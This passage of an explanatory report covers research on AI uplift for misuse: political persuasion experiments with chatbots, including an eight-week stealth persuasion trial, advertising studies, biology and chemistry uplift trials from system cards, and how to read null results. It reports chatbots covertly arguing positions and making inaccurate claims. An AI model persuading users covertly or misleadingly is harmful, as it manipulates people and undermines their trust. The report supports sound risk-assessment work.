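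Autonomy also allows more attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so one person could start many runs at once. If each run had a 20% chance of success and the runs were independent, ten runs would give an 89% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). The real chance would probably be lower, since Yu and colleagues found that the same model tends to follow the same paths, and runs that share a path will often fail together. A trial that gives each participant one target and eight hours would miss this effect. Researchers could measure it by giving every group the same budget and several target networks, then counting how many each group compromises.

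## Persuasion: experiments on chatbots and on political advertisements

Experiments on AI persuasion work much like advertising experiments. Researchers can test persuasion directly instead of using a stand-in task, because arguing with a stranger about tax policy is legal. They can also recruit thousands of participants, so their estimates are far more precise than those from biology or cyber trials. It is less certain that people would have these conversations without being paid.

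### What a paid conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, comes from a team at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The treatment group talked with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved average agreement by 11.8 points, and an earlier version moved it by 8.6. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

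Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preference more than video advertisements usually do, and roughly a third of the effect was still detectable more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign, as Nature Asia (2025)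 points out.

Both studies measured what people said they thought or intended. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) also measured what people did. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. Those the chatbot had tried to persuade were more likely to sign than those who had chatted about a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

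Instructing chatbots to supply facts had the largest effects on support for the petition, but in the second experiment it produced the smallest increase in signing of the eight strategies tested. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Survey answers may therefore predict action as poorly as clicks predicted eBay's sales.

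Hackenburg and colleagues go further and describe the effects on attitudes and behaviour as uncorrelated. They found correlations of 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. This is weak evidence for the claim because, with so few conditions, the 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a moderate relationship could easily exist.

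### What political advertisements do

Research on political advertising has found much smaller effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck combined 59 randomised experiments and found that the effects varied little with the message, the sender or the audience.

The other two studies followed people through the 2020 US presidential election. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an $8.9 million social media campaign against Donald Trump. The two million voters lived in five closely contested states, and the treatment group saw an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months. The campaign had no detectable effect on average turnout. It raised turnout by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by an estimated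 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, although the second figure is no larger than its standard error.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, instead removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the election. The experiment included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements went to supporters of the candidate's own party, and the most common type were fundraising appeals, so many were not meant to change anyone's mind.

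The experiment's null result doesn't rule out an effect that a campaign would pay for. A research brief on the experiment from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, gives an upper limit of 30 net votes for each $1,000 of extra spending, compared with an earlier estimate of six for television. These advertisements could therefore have been up to five times as cost-effective as television.

The 11.8-point effect isn't directly comparable with these results, so it doesn't show that chatbots are many times more powerful than advertisements. A participant in a chatbot experiment spends several minutes on one topic and answers a survey immediately afterwards. The voters in the 2020 experiments scrolled past advertisements for weeks, heard from both sides, and then voted or didn't.

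### From a survey answer to a vote

A chatbot that changes people's minds in an experiment will change an election only if people choose to talk to it and pay attention. The effect must also last until they vote and survive whatever the other side tells them, and they must act on their new opinion.

One field experiment has tested some of these steps directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the political scientists Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned the users to three groups. In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups kept the unmodified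 chatbot for eight weeks, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation as part of the final survey.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the survey question had been a ballot proposal, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The stealth effect is statistically significant on a one-sided test, but its 95% interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069. Because that interval rules out anything close to 0.36, this near-null result is much more informative than Active Site's.

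The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. If that effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 experiments, about 0.14 would remain after a month, still four times the stealth effect.

The published estimates also allow a rough account of where the rest of the effect went.

| Group | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
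| People who had one open conversation | 0.36 |
| People who received a stealth argument, if a chance to raise the topic came within a day of the survey | 0.14 |
| Everyone who received a stealth argument | 0.068 |
| Everyone in the stealth arm | 0.034 |

The drop from 0.36 to 0.14 probably reflects a weaker message. The median stealth conversation had 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the median open one. Fading could account for the next drop. The last is dilution, which affects any experiment in which many people miss the treatment. This breakdown is an inference, and its second row is the least certain. Velez and colleagues warn that the group in that row isn't a random subset, because what people chose to talk about determined who was in it.

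Exposure was low even though the researchers tried hard to increase it. They chose a topic that comes up in conversations about jobs and money, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth arm had encountered the topic. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the platform for all users, and the share rose to 60% by the end.

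Other subjects come up even less often. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. That is a share of conversations, not of people, so someone who has 200 conversations during a campaign would, at that rate, have one about the election.

The choice of participants matters too. The same researchers tested open conversations about basic income on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and found effects of 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another. The effect was 0.36 among the voters they had recruited by email. The tests may have differed in other ways, but most chatbot experiments recruit from Prolific or similar sites, so their participants may be unusually easy to persuade.

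### A worked example

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose an openly persuasive chatbot shifts support for a ballot proposal by 21 points among the people who talk to it, as in the field experiment. Suppose also that 5% of voters would choose to have the conversation, and that 40% of the effect lasts until election day. The shift across all voters is then

$$21 \times 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.42 \text{ percentage points}$$

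The answer depends heavily on the share of voters who take part, and the 5% used here is invented. If 1% took part, the shift would be 0.08 points, and if 20% did, it would be 1.7 points.

The calculation also assumes that people who would seek out the conversation are as easy to persuade as the paid participants. But people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in politics than average, and such people tend to be harder to persuade. If so, the 21-point figure would be too high for them.

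The formula omits counter-messages. If the opposing campaign ran an equally good chatbot and reached as many people, the two effects could cancel out, and an observer comparing the result with the polls would see no change. Each chatbot would still have an incremental effect, because a campaign that stopped using its own while the other continued would lose votes.

### Small effects in close contests

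Even a shift of 0.42 points could decide a close election. Each person who switches sides takes a vote from one total and adds it to the other, so the margin changes by 0.84 points, or 42,000 votes in a contest with five million voters. Alexander Coppock said in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that the small effects he found could decide a close election, and Velez and colleagues make the same point about stealth persuasion.

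The argument's arithmetic is correct, but that doesn't show that any particular small effect exists. Reliably detecting a shift of 0.42 points would take about 220,000 people per arm, far more than any of the chatbot experiments had. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether chatbots could swing a close election through effects of this size.

A company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users could reach people more easily than a campaign, which has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. The company could change its chatbot's instructions overnight, but it would risk discovery. People in the stealth arm were more likely than those in the control arm to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Outsiders could also detect a change by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. A more forceful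 message might persuade more people, but it would be easier to notice.

### What AI adds to human persuasion

Most of the figures so far compare AI with no persuasive message. Measuring uplift means comparing AI with what campaigns already use, such as leaflets, canvassers and advertisements.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this by assigning people to argue with either an AI model or a human. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Another group had a neutral chat with a model as a baseline.

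| Human persuaders | Human effect (points) | AI's advantage (points) | Human effect as a share of AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 | 36% |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 | 56% |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 64% |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 70% |

The last column is calculated from the others. AI's total effect was about 13 points throughout, but its uplift was twice as large for a campaign that relied on ordinary volunteers as for one that could hire coached debaters.

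Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). A propagandist using a chat window would have no reason to limit the AI, so the unlimited comparison is the right one for that setting. The limited comparison may be a better guide to a text-message campaign, where long replies would look odd.

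Comparing humans and AI in different formats can also make AI look more or less persuasive than it is. In part of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the human argument was a video of 30 to 60 seconds and the AI argument was a conversation that could last more than eight minutes. Any difference in persuasiveness combines the effects of the persuader, the medium and the time spent. Format alone can matter a great deal, as in the 2025 experiments, where a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

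Lower cost could make AI matter even if its conversations were no more persuasive than human ones. At the debaters' basic pay of £30 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs £7. If an AI conversation cost 10p, an illustrative figure, a budget of £7,000 would buy 1,000 conversations with debaters or 70,000 with AI. Multiplying each number of conversations by its average effect per conversation gives the AI campaign about 109 times the total change in opinion.

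That advantage depends on finding 70,000 people who are willing to talk. If only 2,000 are, the AI campaign achieves about three times as much as the debaters, and most of its budget goes unspent. A large cost advantage therefore matters most when people see the message without choosing to, as with advertisements or posts in a feed. But messages that people read tend to persuade less than conversations.

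### When the platform chooses the audience

Researchers can compare AI-written and human-written messages at large scale by running both as advertisements on a social media platform. The platforms offer a tool for this, usually called an A/B test, which randomly divides users between two advertisements. But within each half, the delivery system still shows the advertisement to the people most likely to respond, so the two advertisements can reach different audiences, as placebo advertisements do. This is called divergent delivery.

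An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. A human-written message works slightly better than an AI-written one with both undecided and committed voters. The platform predicts that undecided voters will click on the AI-written message, so it shows that message mainly to them.

| Message | Undecided voters persuaded | Committed voters persuaded | Undecided share of audience | Total persuaded |
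|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 6% | 2% | 80% | 5.2% |
| Human-written | 7% | 3% | 20% | 3.8% |

The AI-written message appears to win by 1.4 percentage points, although it is one point worse with every kind of voter.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, observed this in a recruitment campaign for the city of Detroit. They tested 14 advertisements on Facebook with the same target audience of adults under 41. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw advertisements for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw advertisements for a patrol officer. Researchers could correct for differences this small if sex were the only thing that mattered, but Braun and Schwartz are concerned that the system selects people using much more information, which advertisers never see.

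Giving each advertisement its own control arm does not solve the problem either. Each advertisement's effect is then estimated validly for the people the platform chose for it, but the two estimates still describe different people.

An earlier dispute concerned the same issue. Sandra Matz and colleagues found that Facebook advertisements persuaded people better when matched to their predicted personalities. Their study reached more than 3.5 million people, according to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook's delivery system might have shown the matched and unmatched versions to different kinds of people. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team agreed that such systems can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that this was unlikely to explain their own results.

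The chatbot experiments offer some indirect evidence, because researchers rather than a delivery system decided who got which message. In the 2025 study, giving models information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by only 0.43 points, which makes large gains from personal targeting less plausible. The result doesn't settle the dispute, because the models mostly used people's opinions and demographic details rather than their personalities, and the participants weren't buying anything.

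*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the problem is by comparing audiences on 86 characteristics, including the 72 numbers that Meta's system uses to summarise a user. In 3,204 tests with a control arm that saw no advertisement, only 0.16% of the differences between arms were large enough to matter by a common standard, compared with 22% in 181,890 tests of one advertisement against another.

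Most of these researchers work for Meta, and they describe divergent delivery as intentional and useful. An advertiser or propagandist who wants to know which campaign will do better in practice needs to measure the combined effect of the message and the audience the platform finds for it. But a researcher who wants to know whether AI writes more persuasive messages needs to hold the audience constant.

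Burtch and colleagues found no sign of different audiences when both campaigns had the same settings for their goal, budget, bidding and placement. But only three tests in their main sample met all these conditions, and a search over two years found just 17 more. Researchers avoid the problem of different audiences when they assign the messages themselves, as in the chatbot experiments.

A chatbot experiment can still expose its groups unequally when the model chooses when to raise the subject. In the stealth experiment, 65% of people whose chatbot favoured basic income encountered the subject, compared with 56% of those whose chatbot opposed it, because arguments in favour were easier to work into a conversation. The arguments in favour also had the larger estimated effect, 0.057 standard deviations against 0.022. They may have been more persuasive, but they also reached a larger share of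 people, and the people who heard them had initially opposed basic income.

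## Whose uplift matters and how a null result should be read

eBay's search advertising affected new buyers more than frequent ones, but the company could still judge it by total sales, because a sale is worth much the same whoever the customer is. For misuse, the average over a group of volunteers matters less than the effect on the few people who are willing to do serious harm and nearly able to.

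### Adding up harm across groups

The earlier sum of additional successes becomes a measure of harm if each success is weighted by the damage it does:

$$\text{added harm} = \sum_g N_g \times a_g \times \Delta p_g \times D_g$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of people in group $g$, $a_g$ is the share who try to cause harm, $\Delta p_g$ is the rise in their chance of success, and $D_g$ is the damage from each success. A trial estimates only $\Delta p_g$, and only for the kind of people who took part.

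Suppose there are 10 million novices and 100,000 experts, and one person in 1,000 in each group tries.

| Group | People who try | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3 | 2 |
| Experts | 100 | 2% | 4% | 2 | 2 |

The novices have the larger ratio, but the experts gain 100 times as many percentage points. The two groups add the same number of successes, which neither figure shows. If an expert's success did ten times as much damage as a novice's, experts would account for about 91% of the added harm.

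The experts' doubling is also much easier to detect in a trial than the novices' tripling. With the usual 80% power, a trial would need about 1,100 experts per arm, compared with about 78,000 novices.

The example assumes that AI doesn't change how many people try. If AI doubled the number of novices who try, their successes would rise from one to six, so it would add five successes instead of two.

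### Trials with trained scientists

Few AI developers have published uplift trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a trial, and that trial had eight to ten people per group. OpenAI's 2024 study weakly suggested that experts gain more than students. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten among biologists with PhDs and by 0.25 points among students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

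The most detailed evidence on trained people comes from Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write a plan for a difficult virology task. Ten had the model and 11 had only the internet. Graders scored each plan and counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18. A single critical failure would probably have made the plan unworkable.

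People with the model averaged a score of 0.668, 1.97 times the control group's, and 5.8 critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 failures, would be an important warning sign. The ratio was 0.03 below its threshold, a difference far too small to be meaningful with so few people. If each group's average had a standard error of 10% (an illustrative figure), the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.6.

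Anthropic repeated the trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, with 12 people using the model and six using only the internet. It also had the model attempt the task five times by itself.

| Who wrote the plan | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

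(The 5.6 for Opus 4.5 comes from the later card. The figure originally published was 5.8.) People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than the control group, but every plan had at least one critical failure. If none of 12 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%, and in the invented example an expert success rate of only 4% was enough to matter.

The results for Opus 4.6 are a reason not to compare trials too closely. People using it had more failures than people using the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had three days instead of four for their 16 hours of work, or perhaps by chance.

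The warning line also moved between the two trials, from 4.5 failures to 1.8. The 4.3 failures with Mythos Preview would have met the old line but did not meet the new one. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the line, and a stricter one makes sense if a single failure can ruin a plan. The trial's purpose had also changed, from testing for a higher level of danger to gathering evidence about known weapons, for which the company already had safeguards in place. Still, a warning line is less useful if the company moves it when a new model would have crossed it.

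Later studies are even smaller. To test Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave the model to seven chemists with PhDs and only the internet to three others. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but three people are too few to establish what chemists can do without AI.

In another exercise for that model, six biologists each worked with someone skilled in using AI to design a defence against a crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in the disease or the plant's resistance to it, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team, and Anthropic suggests that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists scored slightly higher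 than the generalists.

Every team in both exercises had AI. To find out whether AI can replace a specialist, researchers would need to compare generalists using AI with specialists working without it. Graders of the first exercise estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 days without AI, but nobody did the work without AI to check that estimate.

All of these studies tested written plans, and there appears to be no public wet-lab trial with trained scientists. AI helped novices far more with written questions than with laboratory work. That gap may be smaller for experts, who already have the manual skills and can spot some of a model's mistakes.

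### What worst-case tests can bound

Wallace's team retrained gpt-oss to test a worst case, the most that a capable attacker could get from the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested several versions, including one with its safeguards removed, gave them research tools, and reported the highest score on each automated test. If five versions were equally capable, the highest score would overstate their capability by about 1.2 standard errors on average, which makes a low score more reassuring.

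A worst-case test can bound what the model does by itself on a particular task, but not necessarily what a skilled person can do with it. In the Mythos Preview trial, the model's solo plans scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the plans written by people using it, so some people did better than any of the solo runs. Worst-case tests also leave out most of the harm formula, including how many people would try and how well they would do without AI.

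The bound is useful only while the model scores low. Mythos Preview scored 0.57 on a virology test with images, where experts averaged 0.22, so the test can no longer rule out expert-level knowledge. On one long virology task, Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos Preview scored 0.81. The newer Mythos 5 scored 0.77, which Anthropic attributes to shorter answers that left out steps the graders rewarded. Mythos 5.1 then scored 0.81. A company that switched safeguards on and off at 0.80 would have been reacting mostly to answer length.

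*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the chemical and biological tests, suggests that elicitation may have fallen short in one design task, where it estimates that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. The reviewers agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but they object that this judgement depends on very few people and that no outside organisation checked it. On chemistry, for example, only three experts rated the model's help, and Anthropic reports that two gave it 3 out of 4 and the third gave it 0.

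Such ratings are opinions about uplift, not measurements. Experts testing Mythos Preview often felt it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this might be partly because people find it harder to spot mistakes outside their own field.

### Reasons a trial could be too low or too high

Trials may understate later risk if participants get less out of the models than they could, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Refusals probably explain little of that shortfall, since 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. In Active Site's trial, people with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so lack of use wasn't the main problem. Anthropic has found that getting the best scientific work from a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with AI and often several attempts. If these skills spread, or someone builds them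 into an easy-to-use tool, uplift could rise without a new model.

Simplified tasks, such as those at Active Site with its ready-made laboratory, may have the opposite effect. Suppose $p$ is the chance of succeeding at the laboratory work and $q$ is the chance of then succeeding at everything else an attack requires. With subscripts 1 and 0 for with and without AI, the real uplift is

$$\Delta p_{\text{attack}} = p_1q_1 - p_0q_0$$

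If AI raises $p$ from 5% to 10% and leaves $q$ at 2%, the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The trial would show a gain of 5 percentage points when the real gain is 0.1 points, although the ratio is 2 in both cases. If AI also doubled $q$, the chance of success would rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, a ratio of 4, but the trial would still show a ratio of 2. Simplified tasks can therefore exaggerate the gain in percentage points while understating the ratio.

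Which error is larger depends on the attacker. For a novice working alone, the missing steps are probably the larger problem, so a laboratory trial should overstate the gain in percentage points. A trained scientist may already have a laboratory and materials, so supplying them in a trial is realistic. Poor elicitation is the greater concern for that scientist, and a trial with novices is more likely to be falsely reassuring.

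### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

A result that isn't statistically significant may be compatible with a large effect or with none. Hong and colleagues reported a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the risk ratio on the core tasks, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

To decide whether a null result is reassuring, an assessor should compare the upper end of the interval with a threshold set before the trial, as in an equivalence test. If the whole interval is below the threshold, the trial is evidence that uplift is smaller than the amount that matters. If the whole interval is above it, uplift is too large. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the trial is inconclusive. The Active Site result rules out a fivefold increase for those models, participants and tasks, but not a doubling.

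The threshold also needs a scale, set before researchers see the data so that they can't pick the one that gives the result they want. The upper end of Active Site's interval for the difference in success rates corresponds to roughly a doubling of the control arm's observed rate. The interval for the ratio extends further because it also allows for the control arm's true rate being lower than the observed one. An increase of 2.5 times would therefore be ruled out on the difference scale but not on the ratio scale.

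### When one mistake costs more than the other

An advertiser who misjudges a campaign either wastes money on ads that don't work or misses sales from ads that do. These losses are limited, and the advertiser can usually try again. But an assessor who misses a dangerous increase in uplift could allow a mass-casualty attack. A false alarm also does harm, because safeguards can block legitimate scientists, but the AI company can usually relax them later.

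Let $P$ be the probability that uplift exceeds the threshold, $L$ the loss from failing to act when it does, and $C$ the cost of acting when it doesn't. Acting has the lower expected cost when

$$P > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the assessor should act when $P$ is above 50%, but that threshold falls to about 5% if missing the danger is 20 times as bad.

This can change the response to the Active Site result. The pooled estimate for the core sequence was a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If we assume the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 7% chance that AI more than doubled the success rate. (The same assumption gives a 78% chance of any benefit, which matches the published figure.) An assessor who considers a doubling dangerous, and missing one 20 times worse than a false alarm, should therefore add safeguards despite the null result.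 The 7% is only a rough guide because the pooled analysis was not planned in advance.

The size of $L$ is much less certain. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. The median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in the trial's success rate roughly doubled the estimated risk. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the additional 0.4 percentage points would add $4 billion in expected losses.

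But these are judgements, and they varied widely. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance of such an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. The top of that range is 200 times the bottom, whereas the top of Active Site's interval for the risk ratio is about 11 times the bottom. A larger trial would narrow Active Site's interval but do little to narrow the range of forecasts.

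AI companies have sometimes acted without proof of danger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift, according to the model's *System card* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes the company's decision to treat its reasoning model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for helping to develop new weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It still restricted advanced biology research in the public version and planned to give vetted scientists access to the full model.

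This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a model is safe. It also weakens the incentive to run small trials in the hope of a null result, because a small trial produces a wide interval whose upper end is unlikely to fall below the threshold.

### Trials that take longer than model releases

Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results appeared on 18 February 2026. By then, companies had released newer models that the trial had not tested. On the virology test with images, Claude's best score rose from 0.43 with Opus 4.1, released during the trial, to 0.57 with Mythos Preview.

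A trial's age matters more if it found little uplift than if it found dangerous uplift. If a trial finds dangerous uplift, a more capable model is probably dangerous too, unless it has better safeguards. If a trial finds little uplift, that result may reasonably apply to weaker models but not to stronger ones. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. A weaker model that anyone can download is an exception, because it may reach more people who want to cause harm and its safeguards are easier to remove.

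Benchmarks can help show when a null result is out of date. Anthropic ran the human trials of Mythos Preview on an early version, then compared automated test scores to check that the released model had similar capabilities. Companies could make the same comparison between trials, and treat a null result as expired when a new model scores well above the one tested. This would work poorly once models approach the top of a benchmark, because their scores could not rise much further.

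Safeguards also take time to build. Righetti argues in the METR article that companies should start building them before a trial shows they are needed, and decide in advance which results would make them essential. Filters for dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a company waits for a positive result before it starts, people may have access to a dangerous model while it builds the safeguards. Starting early also gives the company time to reduce how many legitimate requests the filters block before it has to rely on them.

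Even an out-of-date trial can show where safeguards would make a difference. Active Site's participants got usable instructions for growing cells but often got the wrong materials for assembling DNA. In 2025, refusing requests about growing cells would have removed real help, but it would also have affected many harmless users, because growing cells is routine in legitimate research. Refusing requests about assembling DNA would have blocked a lot of bad advice. Those refusals become more valuable as newer models correct the mistakes.
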